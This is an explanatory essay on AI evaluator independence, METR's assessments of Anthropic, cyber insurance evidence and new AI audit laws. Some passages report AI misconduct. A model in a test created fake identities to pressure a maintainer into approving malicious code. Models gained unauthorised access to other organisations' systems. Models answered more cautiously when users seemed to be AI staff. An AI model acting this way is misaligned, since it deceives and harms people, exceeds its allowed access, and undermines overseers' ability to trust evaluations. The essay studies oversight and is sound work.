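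METR compared how quickly a combined benchmark score had risen since October 2025 with how quickly it had risen between March 2024 and then:

acceleration = recent growth per year ÷ earlier growth per year

The estimated speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic would make nearly two years of its former progress in one year. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Part of the increase could also reflect an unusually slow earlier period. Anthropic probably did speed up, but the size of the change is much less certain than "twice as fast" suggests.

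The work also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, which Brinsa (2026) compares in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In public, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the speedup at less than a factor of two. In private, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

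METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public wording was true, but a reader might have imagined a much lower figure, such as 1.3.

Anthropic can reasonably defend its judgement that AI less than doubled the pace of improvement. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace of improvement doubled, then AI alone raised it to about 1.8 times its former level. But the public could not see how close Anthropic's estimate was to two, or how unsure the company was about it.

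METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Anthropic's treatment of the two projects differed in an unexpected way:

| | Review of misalignment risk, October | Assessment of research speed, November |
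|---|---|---|
| What METR used | Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal data and about fifteen interviews |
| Anthropic's rights over the text | Veto, and redaction of any part | Redaction of non-public information |
| What Anthropic redacted | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The review that Anthropic could have blocked was published in full, while the one based on much better access had to omit most of its best evidence, probably because evaluators who see more have more confidential information to remove. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic describes its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

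Anthropic's reason is plausible, because details of how it improves its models would be valuable to competitors, and publishing them might speed up the whole industry. Still, outsiders can't check whether every redaction was necessary. Bot Mutiny reports METR's own view that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

### How the terms changed during 2026

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that most outside assessments used only public information and products that anyone could try. Readers of such assessments often cannot tell exactly how a developer ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result. Developers negotiated deeper access case by case. Some of the paper's co-authors work at METR or Apollo Research. They know these contracts firsthand, but their organisations would also benefit if developers had to give outside assessors more access.

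Access has since improved, at least at Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 12 September that frontier developers let outside evaluators work inside their offices. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company had given six people equipment and a place to work. The misalignment review appeared five days after the announcement, but METR had agreed to it earlier on the old terms.

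Evaluators also have clearer rights to publish. Amodei promised that they could publish their findings and that Anthropic would not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Under its own transparency policy, METR may tell readers when Anthropic has redacted something and whether a conclusion depends heavily on the redacted material. This is useful because readers can give a conclusion less weight if they know evidence is missing.

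Outside reviews still depend heavily on the developer. Midway through the autumn assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on the question, according to Bot Mutiny. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

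If a client withdraws part of its accounts midway through a financial audit, the auditor normally has to consider whether it can still give an opinion. METR had no such standard for its assessment. It disclosed that the check had been dropped, but it could not insist on finishing it.

### Who funds the evaluators

METR relies on donors, and says it took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn assessment. It did accept free tokens, the units in which developers charge for the use of their models, and used most of them to analyse data. So METR has no fee to lose, unlike the auditors in Gujarat, but it does need access to companies, and it noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect that access in future.

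People can also move between reviewers and developers. One member of the METR team had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. The waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues recommend would be a stricter safeguard, but would also make it harder to recruit from a small pool of experts.

The UK AI Security Institute has government funding, so it does not need developers' fees or private donations. It has published a finding that was embarrassing for Anthropic and probably for itself. Bot Mutiny has reported that during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, the model Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. A public body can still come under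 political pressure, and the institute, like METR, depends on developers for early access.

Commercial firms have now joined the non-profits and the public institute. Anthropic says it is working with the consulting company Accenture as an evaluator, and with SecureBio, and is in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Accenture is so large that losing the fee for one evaluation would hardly matter to it. Its other business with the developer could matter much more, as it did for Arthur Andersen at Enron.

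Anthropic's own standard for independence is that an evaluator should not hold shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial requirement more easily than the operational one, because its staff at Anthropic use the company's equipment, offices and tokens. That may be unavoidable, since few developers would let secret data leave their own computers. But it means Anthropic could stop the work at any time without cancelling a payment.

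### The dispute over embedded evaluators

Critics objected to Amodei's plan as soon as he proposed it. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, predicted that evaluators would befriend the staff and find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". She also expected political and commercial concerns, rather than technical ones, to decide what companies redacted.

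Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. The article quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet the independence rules for accountants.

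Some of these criticisms are stronger than others. METR does depend on Anthropic's permission, and personal integrity can't change that. Social ties are a reason for caution, but METR's published criticism is some evidence that it can still speak out despite them. The critics also disagree about the remedy. Chiodo complains that a million documents are no use to an auditor who can't talk to people, but interviewing staff for eleven weeks will create the familiarity he worries about.

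Embedding evaluators at a developer could also distort the tests. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator who tests a model through a staff account may see slightly better behaviour than a customer would.

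In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her personal views, made a different argument about redaction. She says that developers' safety claims are mostly too vague for anyone to verify, so evaluators should investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluators were not lying, but they could form their own opinion of what the evidence meant. They could also tell a demanding evaluator from a friendly one, which is hard when each publishes only a verdict.

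METR's November assessment came six weeks after Cotra's essay and fell well short of that standard. Cotra had accepted that companies can't be perfectly transparent because they need to protect their intellectual property. But when most of the best evidence is missing, outside scientists have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

A regulator could reduce this problem by letting a second team, bound by the same confidentiality rules, read the unredacted report and say publicly whether the evidence supported the conclusion. This would take far less effort than repeating eleven weeks of work. The second team would need to be independent of both METR and the developer.

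### What the published reviews prove

METR has published serious criticism of Anthropic and kept its access. It said the case in the February report was inadequate, and a few months later Anthropic gave it more access than before. This is evidence that evaluators don't always lose access after a harsh report. But it comes from one company, at a time when that company wanted to appear trustworthy. Anthropic had just called for outside evaluators across the industry, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions that the company had filed to go public by late October.

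In one case, preparing for an outside review also uncovered a real problem. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models did, but the search missed some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found the missing transcripts in August, while collecting records for METR. The missing transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

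Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine the 9.2 million, or about 2%, that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. METR did not discover the fourth incident, and Anthropic might have found it anyway, but the request gave someone a reason to recheck records the company thought it had covered. Unlike a review of a finished report, a review that asks for original records can have this benefit even if the reviewer never reads them all.

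The same incidents also show how outside testing can go wrong. All four took place in evaluations built by one outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Mowshowitz describes a letter to Congress in which Anthropic attributed such incidents to the misconfiguration, a more comfortable explanation than misaligned goals. The company later walked the letter back, and Amodei has since agreed that Anthropic could have handled this better.

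These reviews don't give a representative picture of the industry, because evaluators publish only on developers that agree to be examined. Suppose six of ten developers have sound safety practices. If five of those six agree to an examination but only one of the other four does, accurate reviews would find sound practices at five of the six companies examined, or 83%, compared with 60% of all ten. New York's employers could produce the same effect by posting only their better audits.

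The four companies in METR's pilot are all American, and readers learn nothing from it about developers that did not take part. Evaluators could publish a list of their requests to examine developers, with the date of each request and the answer. A refusal would not prove that a company was unsafe, since it might have good security reasons or prefer another evaluator. But customers and lawmakers could at least ask the company why it refused.

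## Insurance claims and incident records

Insurers and some governments keep records of actual losses, which are closer to what buyers care about than clicks or test scores are. Researchers can use these records to check whether organisations that adopted a measure later suffered less harm. In cybersecurity, they usually have, whether the measure was training or a certificate. But these organisations chose to adopt the measure, so they may already have differed from the others.

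### Training and incidents in South Korea

Kweon and colleagues, in *The Utility of Information Security Training and Education on Cybersecurity Incidents*, studied 7,089 organisations and found that those with more security training had fewer security incidents. They used Poisson regression, a standard method for analysing counts. Its basic form is:

ln(expected incidents) = a + b × training + c × other characteristics

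A negative b means that organisations with more training have fewer incidents. If b were −0.2, each extra unit of training would go with 18% fewer incidents, because e^−0.2 is 0.82. The method can adjust for characteristics that the researchers measured, but not for those they didn't, such as how seriously managers take security.

In an earlier study based on a Korean government agency's survey of firms, two of the researchers, Lee and Chai (2018), wrote that companies were investing in security without knowing which kinds of spending reduced incidents. Both worked at Ewha Womans University, so they had less to gain from a favourable result than a training vendor would. But surveys like this one count only the incidents that a firm noticed and was willing to report.

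The finding is more favorable to training than the phishing trials are. Both could be right, since a course may improve habits that fake phishing emails don't test. But the trials are better evidence of what training causes, because the researchers decided who got it.

### Marsh McLennan's comparison with insurance claims

Marsh McLennan owns a large insurance broker, so it knows which clients made claims and what they had said about their security. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, published in 2023, combined clients' answers to a security questionnaire with a year of US claims, from November 2020 to November 2021. It also counted events that clients reported but that caused no insured loss. For each yes-or-no question, the company calculated a "signal strength":

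signal strength = chance of an event if the answer was no ÷ chance of an event if it was yes

These are some of the results:

| Security measure | Signal strength |
|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings on all systems | 5.58 |
| Control of administrator rights on individual computers | 2.92 |
| Simulated phishing at least once a year | 1.76 |
| Extra login check for remote access | 1.25 |
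| Extra login check for administrators | 0.85 |
| Extra login check for the most sensitive data | 0.84 |

Overall, 9.6% of organisations had an event during the year, and 89% ran simulated phishing. If both figures describe the same organisations, about 8.9% of those that ran simulated phishing had an event, compared with 15.6% of those that didn't. That is a much larger benefit than any of the big phishing trials found.

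Marsh McLennan did not give the number of organisations, so readers can't tell how precise the scores are. With 1,000 organisations, the 95% confidence interval for the phishing score would run from about 1.1 to 2.9. The top score is even less certain, because only 4% of organisations lacked the software that enforces secure settings.

The scores below 1 are a good reason not to treat any of these figures as effects. Taken literally, 0.85 means that companies with an extra login check for administrators had about 18% more events. Those companies may have had more worth stealing, or the result may be chance, and similar explanations could apply to the high scores. Marsh McLennan describes the 0.85 as no discernible effect, yet treats scores above 1 as evidence that a measure works. It also considered each measure in isolation, although employers that run phishing tests are probably more likely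 to install updates promptly.

Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reported that organisations which rehearsed their response to a break-in were 13% less likely to have a serious event. Rehearsing does little to prevent break-ins. Marsh suggests that planning encourages other good habits, but well-run organisations may just be more likely to rehearse. The same research ranked awareness training and phishing tests among the four most effective measures. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reported that the research covered thousands of organisations and found that up-to-date content and realistic simulations mattered more than the number of sessions.

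Marsh McLennan earns money from insurance and security advice, and it planned to use the 2023 results in its own model of cyber losses. It has a commercial interest in persuading clients that its data can guide their spending, but it has less reason than KnowBe4 to favour training over other measures.

### Cyber Essentials

The most striking claims figures concern Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme the British government launched in 2014 to protect organisations against common internet attacks. It covers firewalls, secure settings, user accounts, malicious software and security updates, but not staff training. For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself and an outside body reviews its answers. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent testing.

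DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) cites a finding from 2022 claims data that certified organisations made 80% fewer cyber insurance claims than organisations with the same policy and no certificate. Anne W gives a later, higher figure in *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, saying that certified organisations are 92% less likely to claim. She works for the National Cyber Security Centre, which runs the scheme with DSIT.

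Neither source gives the number of policyholders or claims. Suppose 8 of 10,000 certified organisations made a claim, and 10 of 1,000 uncertified organisations did. The certified group would be 92% less likely to claim, with a 95% confidence interval from about 80% to 97%. Even with so few claims, chance would be unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The 92% figure came from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies the certificate. It gets customers through the scheme but loses money if they make many claims. The government also has an interest, because it promotes the certificate. In December 2025 a member of Parliament asked how many organisations had reported cyber incidents and how many had adopted Cyber Essentials beforehand. In his reply, *Cybercrime*, the minister Narayan (2025) said the government did not know whether certified organisations had reported incidents. He then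 cited the 92% as grounds for confidence in the scheme.

DSIT's evaluation surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held one, so it could have tested the insurer's figure. But it did not try to count successful attacks, because these may be infrequent and organisations may not want to disclose them. The certificate holders thought it highly likely that they would have put the same protections in place without the certificate. If they were right, the certificate itself prevented few attacks, even if the protections work well.

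There is separate evidence that the protections work, from two studies cited by DSIT. In a 2015 analysis, the protections dealt with 99% of 200 known weaknesses. In a later study of 20 small and medium-sized firms, the protections dealt fully with 69% of the weaknesses and partly with another 29%.

### How a useless certificate can appear to work

Suppose there are 10,000 firms, of which 2,000 are careful and 8,000 are careless. Each year 1% of the careful firms and 10% of the careless ones make an insurance claim. A certificate goes on sale that has no effect on anyone's security. Most careful firms buy it, but few careless ones do:

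| | Careful firms | Careless firms | Claims | Claim rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With certificate | 1,600 | 400 | 16 + 40 = 56 | 2.8% |
| Without certificate | 400 | 7,600 | 4 + 760 = 764 | 9.6% |

The certified firms are 71% less likely to claim. The seller could truthfully advertise that figure, even though the certificate hasn't prevented any claims. Comparing careful firms that are certified with careful firms that aren't would show this, since 1% of each group claims, but an insurer can't directly observe how careful a firm is.

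A tendency for careful firms to get certified can explain only so much of the difference in claims. If the certificate had no effect, the gap between certified and uncertified firms couldn't be larger than the gap between careful and careless ones. To produce a 92% difference, careless firms would have to be at least 12.5 times as likely to claim as careful ones (1 ÷ 0.08). In DSIT's survey, 35% of certificate holders said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it, which has little to do with being careful. The protections behind Cyber Essentials therefore probably account for some of the difference in claims. Marsh McLennan's figure of 1.76 for phishing tests is much easier to explain even if the tests had no benefit.

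Incidents can also lead organisations to improve their security. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), which interviews many of the same organisations each year, found that those harmed by an incident were more likely to have improved their protections by the next interview. A researcher who compared one year's protections with the previous year's incidents could wrongly conclude that better security makes attacks more likely.

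DSIT could get a better answer by offering free certification to a random half of the small firms that apply for it and giving every applicant the same insurance. If 1% of firms would claim in a year without certification, and certification halved that rate, the trial would need about 4,700 firms in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. The number of live certificates grew by 8,335 in the year to October 2025, so a trial of that size is conceivable.

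### Would insurers demand good AI assurance?

Some people hope that insurance will make AI assurance more reliable. A company that wants to pass an audit may prefer a lenient auditor, but an insurer that pays for accidents should want an accurate one. Suppose an insurer expects 4% of the companies whose chatbots it covers to make a $1 million claim each year. If a $5,000 assessment of each company reduced that to 3%, the insurer would save an average of $10,000 per company in claims. It could pay for the assessment and still lower the premium. If the assessment didn't reduce claims, a competitor could skip it and charge less.

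The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry think tank, makes a cautious version of this argument about cybersecurity. It calls cyber insurance "a potentially powerful, though still under-realised, governance mechanism" that can encourage better practices.

Insurers' experience with security training is a reason for doubt. Insurers stood to lose money from phishing, yet firms such as CFC and Chubb asked applicants whether they trained staff, not whether the training worked. Marsh McLennan says that recommendations about security measures had typically relied on expert opinion. Insurers made 12 kinds of measure, including training, a minimum requirement for cover before Marsh McLennan compared them with claims. Most insurers emphasised three of these measures, none of which got the highest score in the comparison.

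Part of the reason may be that asking whether a firm has a security measure can help an insurer predict claims even if the measure prevents none. In the example above, an insurer would be right to charge certified firms less, because they are less likely to claim. A discount is therefore weak evidence that a certificate improves security. The discount can also remove the difference in claim rates that justified it. If it persuaded all 10,000 firms to buy the useless certificate, 8.2% of certified firms would claim, and the insurer would lose money on its low premiums.

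*The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance*, a 2020 study of how insurers assess risks and handle claims, describes checks that covered only whether a client had changed its business or made a claim in the past 12 months. It also reports that clients' staff were likely to be reluctant to tell insurers how well their protections worked.

Insurers can still learn from losses. When ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, increased from 2019 onward, insurers raised their requirements and refused some applicants. They had a strong incentive to learn and plenty of claims to learn from. With AI, they have that incentive only where they cover the losses, and they have far fewer claims.

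### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is trying to combine assurance and insurance in one business. Fortune (2025) reported that the start-up had raised $15 million, with Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann among the investors. AIUC argues that private insurance "unlocked" earlier technologies such as electricity and cars, according to Insurance Journal (2025). It describes its standard, AIUC-1, as "SOC-2 for AI agents".

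AIUC-1 sets requirements for data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and effects on society. To be certified, a company that sells an AI agent must pass technical tests and a review of its operational and legal controls. It must renew the certificate every year and have the agent retested at least quarterly, according to *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, a promotional profile. Quarterly tests are an advantage over a yearly audit because developers change their models often.

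AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, and the audit firm Schellman collects audit evidence and writes detailed reports. According to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, BSI audits a client's policies, processes and operational controls for the scheme.

AIUC also offers insurance for losses such as leaked data, defamatory answers, and false statements that an AI system presents as fact. According to the promotional profile, safer systems get better terms, and AIUC won't insure riskier ones until their problems are fixed.

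AIUC promotes the standard, tests the product, awards the certificate and sells the insurance. Whether this makes its tests stricter depends largely on who pays the claims. Suppose a risky customer would pay $30,000 for certification and $100,000 for insurance, and its expected claims are $150,000 a year. If the company selling both had to pay those claims itself, it would lose $20,000 on average, so it should turn the customer away. If it instead passed the risk to another insurer for a 15% commission on the premium, it would earn $45,000 by accepting the customer.

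A company that certifies an AI agent can be too lenient even if it also insures the agent and bears the losses. If expected claims were $120,000, an ordinary insurer would reject a $100,000 premium, but a company that also collected a $30,000 certification fee would make a $10,000 profit. The company also has little financial reason to test for harms the policy doesn't cover, such as those to people who never find out what the agent did.

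Schellman says it works only as an independent assessor and has no conflicts of interest. That may be true of its own role, but AIUC runs the tests that show how the agent behaves. Because AIUC has both test results and a link to the insurance, it is unusually well placed to check whether the certificate predicts losses. It could publish the number of certified agents, their scores and the claims that followed, and let an outside statistician examine the records.

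### Insurers and AI losses in 2026

Many insurers are starting to exclude AI risk from their policies. Jergler (2026) wrote in August, in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, that insurers appeared to be preparing to do so. Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that by November exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and professional liability policies, which cover mistakes in a client's work.

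Other policies do not mention AI. In September, Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reported that most insurers were silent on it and that the market had no clear standard. Both silence and exclusions can lead to disputes after a loss. For example, an accountant whose policy excludes losses "arising out of" AI might send a client a wrong figure that a chatbot suggested and a colleague approved. The insurer and the accountant may then disagree about whether AI caused the loss. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new exclusions.

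Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh has an interest in keeping AI insurable because brokers earn money by arranging cover. Erin Kenneally says insurers are writing AI out of policies faster than they are writing it in. Her interest is different, because her company, DLTASKOP, aims to sell underwriters the evidence they need to price AI risk. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) also reports that standard cybersecurity measures did not help in 92% of AI incidents, though that figure depends heavily on what counts as an AI incident.

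An insurer that excludes AI losses has no financial reason to check whether a customer's AI assurance is good. One whose policy is silent on AI may have to pay for such losses, but it probably hasn't priced in that risk. The argument that insurers will demand good assurance therefore applies mainly to policies that expressly cover AI. Exclusions could increase demand for those policies, since companies that lose cover may look for a replacement.

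### Why incident records cannot yet settle the question

Insurers have too few AI claims to tell good assurance from bad. In the chatbot example, the insurer would need about 5,300 customers with the assessment and 5,300 without it for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4% to 3% in the share of customers who claim. By the time the insurer had collected a few years of data, the developers would have replaced the models.

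Public lists of AI incidents have a different gap, because nobody knows how many systems are in use or how heavily people use them. Suppose a list has 40 incidents for one chatbot and 10 for another. If the first handled 100 million conversations and the second 5 million, the second looks safer on the list but had five times as many incidents per conversation.

The number of incidents a company reports also depends on how many it detects. A developer that detects 80% of its 50 incidents can report 40, while one that detects 20% of its 100 can report only 20 and will seem more careful. Anthropic found its fourth cybersecurity incident only because it searched its records again, and a company that never searched would have had nothing to disclose. Assurance could increase the number of reported incidents at first if it taught companies to notice them.

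AI losses may also arrive all at once. If 10,000 customers each have a 1% chance of a claim in a given year, and their failures are independent, an insurer can expect about 100 claims a year. If they all use the same model and one flaw affects everyone, the insurer might receive no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 10,000 claims in the other, so it could learn very little about the risk from several years without claims.

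Insurers have the weakest incentive to prevent the largest disasters. If an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected loss to society is $100 million a year. An insurer with $1 billion would go bankrupt after losing that much, so its own expected loss is at most $100,000 a year. It would have no financial reason to spend more than this on prevention, even if a $5 million assessment would remove the danger. Most policies also limit the payout, which lowers the figure further.

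### What a usable data set would contain

For common losses, insurers could collect much better evidence than they have now. The 2020 study of cyber insurance raised the idea of a data set that competing insurers would share, and the Geneva Association has also called for better data sharing. For AI, such a data set would need:

- every insured system, including those that never had an incident, with its version, its purpose and how much people used it;
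- the assurance each system received, including who did it, who paid, the date, and any failed tests;
- the company's size, its other safeguards and its incidents before the assurance;
- all incidents that met a common definition, including near misses and losses too small for a claim, with how the company discovered them;
- the cost of each incident, including harm to people outside the company;
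- the applicants that insurers refused, and their later incidents where these are known.

Insurers have commercial reasons to keep claims data private, and customers would not want competitors to read about their failures. An independent body could hold the records and publish only totals.

Even with all this information, companies that choose better assurance might have fewer accidents because they were already more careful. An insurer could avoid this problem by randomly assigning assessments among its new AI customers, provided it searched everyone's records equally thoroughly and offered everyone the same cover at the same price until the comparison ended.

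## Independence and evidence requirements in laws and standards

Governments could require the evidence that insurers have rarely asked for. Several new laws, agreements and standards call for outside examination of AI companies, and their wording will affect what assurance firms need to sell, much as the HIPAA rule and PCI DSS affected what security training firms needed to sell. The important details are who chooses, pays and approves the auditor, what the auditor may see, what the public may read, and whether anyone has to show that the audits work.

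### Annual audits in Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York already regulated these companies, but Latham & Watkins (2026) found no similar audit duty in either state's law. The Illinois duty begins on 1 January 2028.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each company must publish a safety framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The act defines these as risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident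 of certain kinds. An outside auditor must check every year whether the company has followed the act's rules on these frameworks and on related disclosures.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. These rules prevent a developer from paying a bonus for a favourable report, but the auditor still has an incentive to keep the client. Suppose an auditor charges $2 million a year and hopes to keep the work for five years. A harsh first report wouldn't reduce that year's fee, but it could cost the auditor $8 million in later fees. The act doesn't limit how long an auditor may serve or stop a developer from changing auditors every year. In Gujarat, a three-year limit did not produce honest reports while plants still chose their own auditors.

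No public body approves the auditors. They must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety, but the developer first judges whether a firm qualifies. The act sets no penalty for an auditor who writes a false report. Developers face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. A developer can also be fined for breaking its own framework, so it has a financial reason to prefer an auditor who overlooks the breach.

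The act is stronger on access, entitling auditors to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. METR had no such right when Anthropic dropped a planned check during the autumn assessment. However, a developer may forbid auditors to take notes or copy documents, and may let them read the materials only on its premises. These restrictions can protect secrets that would help attackers, but they make the auditor's work harder for anyone else to check.

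The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer makes the redactions itself and must explain them as far as secrecy allows. Under the act, even the state agency and the Attorney General have access only to a redacted report. Without a lawsuit, perhaps no public official can see all the evidence behind the auditor's conclusion.

A developer also sets the risk thresholds in its own framework. For example, it could promise extra safeguards for any model that helps at least 30% of novices complete a dangerous laboratory task. If its new model helps 25%, an auditor could confirm that the developer followed its framework, even though many experts might find 25% alarming.

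But the Illinois audit could be much more than checkbox assurance. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, which goes further than collecting attendance records. The same section of the act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could therefore test whether the developer's published claims are true, though a cautious one might only confirm that the required documents exist. How far audits go will depend on how auditors and the Attorney General interpret "compliance".

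### California's register and verification organisations

California has started by regulating the auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). One creates a public register of AI auditors, and the other lets the state designate independent verification organisations.

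From January 2029, the first law bars anyone from selling or carrying out a "covered" audit without registering (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit is one that examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A bank that hires a red team only to protect its reputation could still use an unregistered firm.

The company under audit can choose and pay the auditor. Auditors may not examine their own work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. A person who had an important role in the subject of the audit must wait 12 months after leaving the company before auditing it. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law only forbids them to seek or accept one during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work there could write a lenient report and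 apply soon after the audit ends.

AB 1405 comes closer than the Illinois act to requiring evidence that audits work. When they register, auditors must describe the basis for any claims they make about the accuracy, reliability or validity of their methods. Some might report how often they found planted faults in a trial, while others might cite only 20 years of experience, which is weaker evidence. The law doesn't set a minimum standard for this evidence or require the state to check it. Auditors who make no such claims don't have to provide any.

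The auditor must tell the client about any gaps in the evidence or in the access it received. Disclosing these gaps would help readers, but the law entitles only the audited company to the report and doesn't require publication. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for ten years, so a later investigator could check the work.

Registered firms must display their registration number in advertisements for covered audits. The state will publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement, but few customers are likely to look it up. A number issued by California could reassure them as TRUSTe's seal did, even though registration mainly shows that the firm supplied information and paid a fee.

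Enforcement relies heavily on reports of misconduct, which was a weakness of New York City's law. California's version is stronger because it protects auditors' employees who report violations, and these employees are much more likely than job applicants to know about a bad audit. Licensed accountants can meet the independence rules by following their profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them.

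The second law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state until January 2028 to write criteria for designating verification organisations. Applicants must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they plan to use. The state must also develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These procedures could cover conflicts of interest and poor record-keeping. Hiring a designated organisation is voluntary, and these organisations may charge market rates to the companies they assess. Their annual reports to the state must describe their methods and any relevant changes in funding, but need not include their assessment results.

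An early version of SB 813 offered developers a much larger reward. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. This protection is worth most to developers that expect to be sued, so it could have attracted risky companies to the most lenient certifier, as Edelman argued about privacy seals. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the case.

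Some supporters of these laws had an interest in the result. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, as the bill's source. BABL AI, which sells audits, supported AB 1405, and its founder testified for it. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft. Its representative called the draft "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging auditors, according to Citizen Portal, a site that summarises public meetings. Businesses that might have to pay for audits also have an interest, but the objection was reasonable. The state has since set deadlines of 2028 for writing criteria for verification organisations and 2029 for opening the register.

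Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its legislature has told a commission to study how the state could license AI auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, which advised legislators on the Illinois and California measures, expects Virginia to consider a bill in early 2027.

### The White House accord

The fastest timetable comes from an accord with no legal force, which Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed with the White House in September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls it "nonbinding".

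In early December the companies agreed on dates. By 31 December each should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

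A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. The contract would count whether the auditor spent six months testing the company's most capable models or two weeks reading its policies. The companies would repeat a mistake from security training if they treated hiring an auditor as the achievement.

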